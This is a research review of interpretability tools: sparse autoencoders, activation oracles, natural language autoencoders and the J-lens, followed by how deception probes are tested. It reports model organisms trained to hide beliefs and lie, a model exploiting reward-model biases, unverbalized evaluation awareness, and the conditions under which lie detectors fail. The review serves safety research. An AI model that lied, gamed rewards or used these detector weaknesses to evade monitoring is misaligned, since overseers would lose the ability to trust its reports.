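By contrasting prompts, researchers can find only the concepts they thought to look for. Someone looking for dishonesty may write a thousand prompt pairs and never learn that the model is guessing how a grader will score its answer. Other methods start from the activations and return candidate concepts, either as entries in a learned dictionary or as words. Most need no labelled examples, but someone has to work out what the candidates mean and whether to believe them.

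### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list $z$, with one strength for each dictionary entry, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat a$:

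$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, so apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, the reconstruction is $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \cdots$, the sum of features that the superposition hypothesis describes. The function $f$ sets most strengths to zero. One common version, JumpReLU, replaces each number below its entry's threshold with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Another, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest numbers.

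Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to minimise

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active entries, and $\lambda$ is the price of each. Suppose the activation is $(2, 0.3)$ and the dictionary contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Using both entries reproduces the activation exactly, at a cost of $2\lambda$. Using only the first leaves an error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, at a cost of $0.09 + \lambda$. The second entry is worth using only if $\lambda$ is below 0.09.

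Real dictionaries have far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Each had about 131,000 entries, of which only 10 or 11 on average were active at a time. Nobody specifies the concepts, but the training text affects which ones get entries. An entry for a common topic reduces the reconstruction error more often than an entry for a rare one, so a rare concept may get no entry.

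Each entry has an encoder vector for reading and a decoder vector for writing. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vector as the concept direction, because the encoder vector may also have to cancel other features, as logistic regression weights do. To steer with an entry, they set its strength to a chosen value, decode, and add back the original error $a - \hat a$, so that the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct stays the same.

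### Labelling the entries and searching for deception

After training, an entry is only a number and a direction. Language models write most of the labels. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the usual procedure:

1. Collect passages that activate the entry most strongly, passages that activate it less, and random passages that don't activate it.
2. Ask a language model to describe what kind of text activates the entry.
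3. Show a model new passages, have it predict the entry's activity from the description, and score the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Averaging these scores over a dictionary can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most entries each respond to one particular pair of tokens, while a few uninterpretable entries do all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommend giving more weight to entries that are active more often.

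An analyst looking for deception could search the labels for words such as "lying", but an entry with that label may respond to the word itself, or to stories about liars, without being active when the model deceives someone. The analyst could instead run honest and deceptive texts through the model and rank the entries by the difference in their average activity. This again requires contrasting texts, and the ranking can also reflect other differences between them. The advantage over a single fitted direction is that the analyst can read the passages that activate each of the top entries and see what separates the two sets.

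Smith and colleagues caught a mistake this way when comparing harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. One of the entries that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on the same data could have learned to detect punctuation, and its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### Labels on networks that have learned nothing

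A description can predict when an entry is active, and so get a high label score, even if the entry reflects nothing the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen entries, then tried to use each description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

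In the largest model, descriptions of entries from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, though the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. One explanation they offer is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network largely preserves this structure. An SAE can then recover an entry for a particular word, and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

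However, entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. So although the control shows that a high score is not evidence of learning, some high-scoring entries may still reflect it. An entry that responds to many differently worded lies is a more credible representation of deception than one that depends on a particular word.

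### Asking a model about an activation

Each short label describes one entry, but other readouts use a language model to describe the whole activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) trained models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations, extending earlier work on narrower sets of questions. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives an activation in place of a token's vector, followed by a question in plain language, and writes an answer.

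Training the oracle requires questions about activations whose answers are already known. For example, a researcher can give the model a system prompt, record activations from the conversation that follows, and ask the oracle what the prompt was. Karvonen and colleagues mixed such questions with yes-no classification and prediction of the surrounding text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) used the same mixture for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with about one million examples and 36 hours of training on a single processor.

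An oracle needs no new training data for each concept, but the question still has to name the concept. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". It asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour the option that comes last.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings of the question also changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. The oracles confidently made up answers, and a question gives an oracle material for a plausible one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from models with a secret word could give oracles blind spots for particular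 concepts instead of making them better at reading those concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the question altogether. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is a piece of text. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation $a$ and writes a description $t$ of fewer than 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Together they minimise the average of

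$$\|a - R(t)\|^2, \qquad t \sim V(a).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text that preceded each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor accounted for 30–40% of the variance in activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

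Some claims in the descriptions are about the input text, so they are easy to check, and many were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

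Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated. They obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated this belief. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of responses flagged or left it unchanged.

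These results suggest that the descriptions contain real information about the belief, but the rate does not measure how often the model holds it. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model openly mentioned its suspicion in more responses than the NLA flagged, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a long response.

Editing a description also changed the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each description and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

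### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the model's vocabulary as the list of candidate concepts. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks tokens by how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce them, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vectors at position $t$ and every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each such change. The J-lens uses its average over positions and over 1,000 prompts,

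$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. The lens then multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies the model's unembedding $W_U$, which gives a score for every token. Each token therefore has its own direction, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives an older method called the logit lens. The two agree in the last few layers, but the J-lens also produces sensible words in earlier ones, although not in roughly the first third of the model.

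There are more tokens than dimensions, so many combinations of token directions could produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be produced by combining a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The nearest point in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test whether this small part matters. The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the direction for the model's choice, such as soccer, with the direction for another item, such as rugby. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then took ordinary concept vectors, computed from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby", and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest.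 The part inside the J-space held only 6–7% of the variance, but using it succeeded in 59% of trials. Using the rest succeeded in 5%, even though the researchers had scaled both parts to the same size.

The J-lens is built from effects on output tokens, so its results are bound to have some link with the model's output. Tests are more informative when the concept doesn't appear in that output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens ranked "nine" highly in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the copied text contained neither number. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick".

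A word's absence from the readout proves much less than its presence. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it can miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with an adjective, it did so correctly, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only if the prompt had asked for the part of speech. Similarly, a model could in principle use a fact about its own dishonesty without a word for dishonesty appearing in the readout.

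### Comparisons with supervised directions

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can also use these methods to detect it or steer with it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with supervised methods on both tasks in *AxBench*. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope entries. The supervised methods received 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. The detection test used about 72 more, including passages where a related word had a different meaning. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

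| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

Choosing the SAE entry with labelled examples instead of by its automatic label closed about nine-tenths of the detection gap to the difference in means. A suitable entry often existed, but choosing by label selected a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour individual tokens over abstract concepts. The score for word counts also suggests that many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to detecting deception, where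 an honest and a dishonest answer may use the same words.

Jørgensen and Hansen have since partly rebutted the steering result. They matched entries in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and chose a steering strength for each entry separately. On several forums, the chosen entries steered about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, though overall they steered less well than prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and entries with little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result is good evidence that a well-chosen entry can steer, but AxBench tested something harder, whether an SAE can steer towards a concept that somebody else has picked.

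Smith and colleagues made the comparison closest to a safety application, trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a few SAE entries to capture the essential concepts without accidental features of the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests. Some of the 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. The 3,850 final test examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

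A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. About 20 entries together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE's reconstruction lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on it scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the raw activations.

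Smith and colleagues are unsure why. The SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent may mix too many concepts for a short list of entries to capture. The probe performed better and needed fewer resources. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports this on more tasks. It found that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The two projects share some researchers, so they are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

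SAEs also did poorly in a more open-ended comparison in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor had to find the root cause of this behavior. It could do so with an NLA, without seeing the training data, but an SAE did not reliably help. The SAE had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the biases. The descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer also left out the connecting idea.

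### When a dictionary is worth using

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic properties. After the harmful-intent results and similar findings elsewhere, it made SAE research a lower priority and turned to subjects such as the differences between related models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a broader move from complete reverse-engineering towards methods that researchers can test on current models.

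Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and for finding faults in datasets, as with the question marks. An SAE for one model can also help check data intended for another, because the fault is in the text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool" and present a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

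The case for discovery is stronger than the case for detection, but simpler methods can work too. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find faulty datasets by, for example, reading the passages on which an ordinary linear probe scores highest. This takes little extra work when a probe already exists, but it helps less when nobody knows what the probe should detect. In that case, an SAE or an NLA can supply a first hypothesis. An NLA's output is easier to read than an SAE's but more likely to contain invented details.

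If a researcher can name the concept and label about a hundred examples, a supervised direction is the better choice. For steering, this should be the difference in means, and for detection, either the difference in means or logistic regression. A dictionary is worth trying when the concept is unknown, or when the contrasting texts may differ in an unintended way. Once the researcher has found a candidate concept with the dictionary, they should write new contrasting texts for it and fit a supervised direction to those, instead of relying on the dictionary entry as a detector.

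## Testing whether a readout detects the concept

A concept direction gives a score to any activation, even one from text unrelated to the concept. To test whether a high score means the concept is present, researchers compare scores with labels on new examples that are less and less like the training data. They also check whether something simpler could explain the result. Much of this work is about deception, where probes that are nearly perfect on one dataset often fail on another.

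### Apollo Research's deception probe

Many recent studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. In its training data, factual statements follow an honest or a deceptive instruction, as in LAT's honesty template, but here logistic regression learns to predict the instruction from the activations. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remaining activations, such as those for "The blue whale is the", come before the word that makes the statement true or false, so they can reflect only the effect of the instruction.

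To score a new response, the method averages the probe's output over the response's tokens. The AUROC was above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Using the probe to flag responses also requires a threshold, which the researchers meant to set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses. They reported that the probe then detected 96% of the lies in a role-play dataset. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by repeating an apparent mistake in the published code, which calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies.

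AUROC measures only ranking, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it. Later studies therefore often also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The two measures can differ sharply. In one test in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies, because its threshold was set on other texts and was too high for these.

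### Held-out data, new domains and baselines

The easiest check is to score held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for deliberately false ones. Linear probes on the last token of the response had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out examples.

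Such a score rules out memorisation, but any difference between the honest and deceptive training examples also appears in the test examples. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe for the 27B model detected these failed lies and the successful ones almost equally well (AUROC 0.998 and 1.000). It had therefore learned to detect the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention the prompt creates, but not whether the answer was false.

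Testing a readout on new domains is a harder check. Kumar also used role-play conversations and responses from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The AUROCs for the 27B model were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
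| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is worse than guessing. The probe scored the honest response higher than the deceptive one in about 85% of comparisons, so whatever it had learned to associate with deception in the factual data was associated with honesty in MASK. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the test data did not improve transfer on average.

A text-only baseline shows whether the activations were needed. Kumar trained a classifier on word frequencies, and its AUROC was about 0.56 for the 1B model and 0.48 for the 27B model. The probes clearly used something that word counts don't capture. But word frequencies don't indicate which answers are false, so this baseline is easy to beat. A fairer one is a prompting baseline, in which a language model is prompted to classify whether the transcript contains a lie. In the AxBench comparison of ordinary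 concepts, prompting was almost as accurate as the difference in means. A probe may still be useful if it takes less compute than a second model or detects lies that can't be detected from the text.

### Control tasks and confounds

A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, and a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels if there are fewer training examples than dimensions. A control task tests for this by retraining the probe on random labels. If every example gets its own random label, accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. Higher accuracy suggests that related examples are in both the training and test sets.

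In a more demanding version, the researcher assigns one random label to each group of examples, such as all those with the same system prompt, and uses the same label for that group in training and testing. If a probe predicts these labels as well as it predicted deception, it could have produced the original result just by recognising individual system prompts.

Al Zami and colleagues used a related check that involves no training. They tested whether their directions scored better than 1,000 random directions on the same data. The data came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. In one of its datasets, models say whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. One of the studied directions had an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama-3.3-70B's responses in this dataset, but the central 95% of random directions had AUROCs as high as 0.926.

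Random directions can do so well because lies and honest responses in this dataset mostly use different words. Llama denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies (89.9%) but in only 135 of its 2,000 honest responses (6.8%). Flagging every denial as a lie therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

To remove this confound, Al Zami and colleagues kept only responses that consisted of exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Three directions extracted from deceptive and honest role-play scored 0.712–0.721, below the upper limit of 0.733 for random directions. They also built a knowledge direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction scored 0.793. It also beat the random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which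 had only 34 lies. The identical replies still follow different questions, so the topic remains a possible confound.

Style caused an even larger failure in the Gemma 3 study. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic. The 27B model's probe fell to an average AUROC of 0.485, and it scored no higher than 0.544 on any style. After Kumar added training examples in four of the styles, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model.

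Kumar concludes that the collapse in the largest model comes entirely from narrow training data. However, the two figures for the 27B model come from different layers. At the layer where the new probe scored 0.983, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. The added styles therefore raised the score by about 0.06, and most of the apparent recovery came from the change of layer. Kumar also acknowledges that the improved probe may only recognise the deceptive system prompt more reliably, so the result doesn't show that it detects deception.

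Kumar largely ruled out one possible confound, the model's uncertainty about its next token. Lying models tend to be less certain, so a probe might measure uncertainty instead of deception. When Kumar removed the part of the probes' scores that uncertainty could explain, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

### A lie requires a belief

All these checks compare scores with labels, but the labels for lies are in doubt. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and nobody can observe that belief directly. A detector's name can also be misleading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reviews eight published probes and notes that developers often train "deception" probes on what are effectively labels for lies, which leaves out deception by true statements.

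Liars' Bench defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. It contains 72,863 responses in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several of them. In one, the model has to convince the user of something that contradicts its established belief about itself, for example that it is human. In another, researchers trained models to assume that the user has a particular gender and then to deny knowing it. In a third, the model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects in a harmful context, and a response counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gave earlier. On most of the datasets, probes like Apollo's had a balanced accuracy close to chance.

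Some of these failures may come from the labels. The multiple-choice questions are from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of its questions may have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. They also had a language model check the marked answers in the Liars' Bench dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with 34% of the marked answers for supposed lies and 13% for honest responses. The checker can be wrong too, and the effect on the probes' scores is unknown.

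Models trained to lie pose a different problem. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Asking the model isn't reliable either. When they asked an ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B about hidden goals and training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 questions.

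They therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason in text before answering. In one, the hidden belief is that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, this model mentions the user's gender in its reasoning and uses the feminine form "allée". When asked for the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing it, and then does so. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning contained clear signs of the hidden belief.

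Because they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, they also tested whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. The newer Qwen models used the assumed gender in 78% of cases where it was relevant, compared with 49% for a Liars' Bench model that was supposed to assume the user was male. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the newer models hold the belief.

The procedure is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. Showing that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method has exposed, and would omit any belief the model never revealed in any setting.

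### Instructed, trained and spontaneous lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these trained lies and on instructed ones. To produce the instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying. The first detector was a probe of Apollo's type. For the second, their own Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether its last message was a lie and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The third, an older method, uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and needs no access to activations. The fourth was a prompting baseline in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the response and the reasoning before it.

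The table gives median balanced accuracy and AUROC for the detectors other than the judge, on the Qwen models before and after training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-type probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

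The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82, but this comparison favours the judge because the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning contained evidence of them. The Apollo-type probe still ranked many lies above honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold no longer separated the two.

Greater capability doesn't seem to explain the drop. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. To separate the effect of training from that of the lie's subject, Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to conceal the user's gender, without training it to do so. The Apollo-type probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie whether the model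 was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its drop came from training the model to lie.

Spontaneous lies, which no prompt asks for, may be even harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector whose AUROC on instructed and spontaneous lies combined was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at the threshold used in practice it flagged only 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. Good results on instructed lies are therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch spontaneous ones, which matter most for safety.

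### One probe or several

If deception takes different forms in a model's activations, a researcher might need a different probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer and the factual statements each explained less than 3%. In the same analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

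They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard Apollo instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised this to 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset would have given 0.797, but they chose those probes by their results on the same datasets, so some of the gain is luck.

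Two further tests suggest that this isn't all luck. When the researchers split each dataset in half and chose the best of the 16 probes on one half, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe designed for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight, which suggests that many of the probes share a more general signal. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps in choosing a probe, but it doesn't always identify the best one.

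The standard probe's worst score was 0.374, on MASK questions whose answers the model knew. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about known software problems. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to departures from the assigned role, which would include answering honestly in this case.

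*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why probes can score below 0.5. If the prompt calls for the true answer in every training example, the labels can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the prescribed answer. In a yes-no test where the prompt calls for false answers, the true answer is always the opposite of the prescribed one, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0.1 for truth. The low score doesn't mean that the model no longer represents the truth. In one experiment, two probes with perfect scores on held-out examples like those in training scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same test. The probe in the Boeing example had different training data, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but the cause may be similar.

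*Rift* (2026) argues the opposite, that deception has a largely shared geometry. A probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, and the paper also reports transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers repeated the language test with filler words to equalise their length. Switching language or model family is a real change of domain, but it can leave the type of lie and the instruction to tell it much the same. The results are therefore compatible with the failures on MASK and spontaneous lies.

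### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to explain why truth probes sometimes transfer to new domains and sometimes don't. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, they propose that a model's activations contain some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in several and some that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain may pick up a mixture of these.

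Their first five datasets cover different types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils;
- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor;
- ethical, such as whether an action was right.

Each type had about 1,200 statements except the ethical one, which had 4,000. Ying and colleagues also created two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked a model science questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. The belief problem arises again here, because the expert's statement may have changed what the model believes.

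In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects, and Ying and colleagues count it as the lie. On this dataset, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked departures from the user's expectation would have an AUROC near 1.

Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 when the training and test data came from the same domain. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others. But probes trained on the other domains scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. In the other direction, a probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Yet when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well in each as the best individual probe.

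This recovery shows that one direction can work in both domains even when probes transfer poorly between them. But such a direction needn't represent anything the domains share. Suppose the activations for true and false statements are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ in one domain, and at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in another. A probe trained on the first domain, $(1,0)$, gives every statement in the second a score of zero. Joint training can find $(1,1)$, which classifies all four points correctly, even though the model represents truth in two unrelated ways.

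The same point weakens an argument by Kumar, who rejects the idea of a single deception direction partly because the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. The linear probes that scored 0.998 or more were also single directions, so the low score shows only that the first principal component was the wrong direction. Kumar also argues from the probes' poor transfer between domains. That result shows that the probes found different directions, but no probe in that test was trained on all the domains at once.

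To find both general and domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five directions at right angles to one another, all with high accuracy across domains. They then removed these and the directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Probes trained on what was left still worked in their own domain but were near chance in the others. In a separate experiment, they erased the linear information about one type of truth. Probes for other types still worked where they had been trained but transferred to only some of the remaining domains, as expected if some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

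### Predicting transfer from geometry

Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one will work in the other's domain. The ordinary cosine similarity did so only moderately, with an $R^2$ of 0.56. They got 0.98 with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^T \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^T \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^T \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

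where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The covariance gives little weight to dimensions in which those activations hardly vary.

For example, let $w_A = (1, 5)$ and $w_B = (1, -5)$. Their ordinary cosine is $-24/26 \approx -0.92$, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the test activations are uncorrelated across the two axes, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.0001 along the second. The Mahalanobis cosine is then $0.9975/1.0025 \approx 0.995$, because the probes' weights differ only on the second axis, which barely affects their scores.

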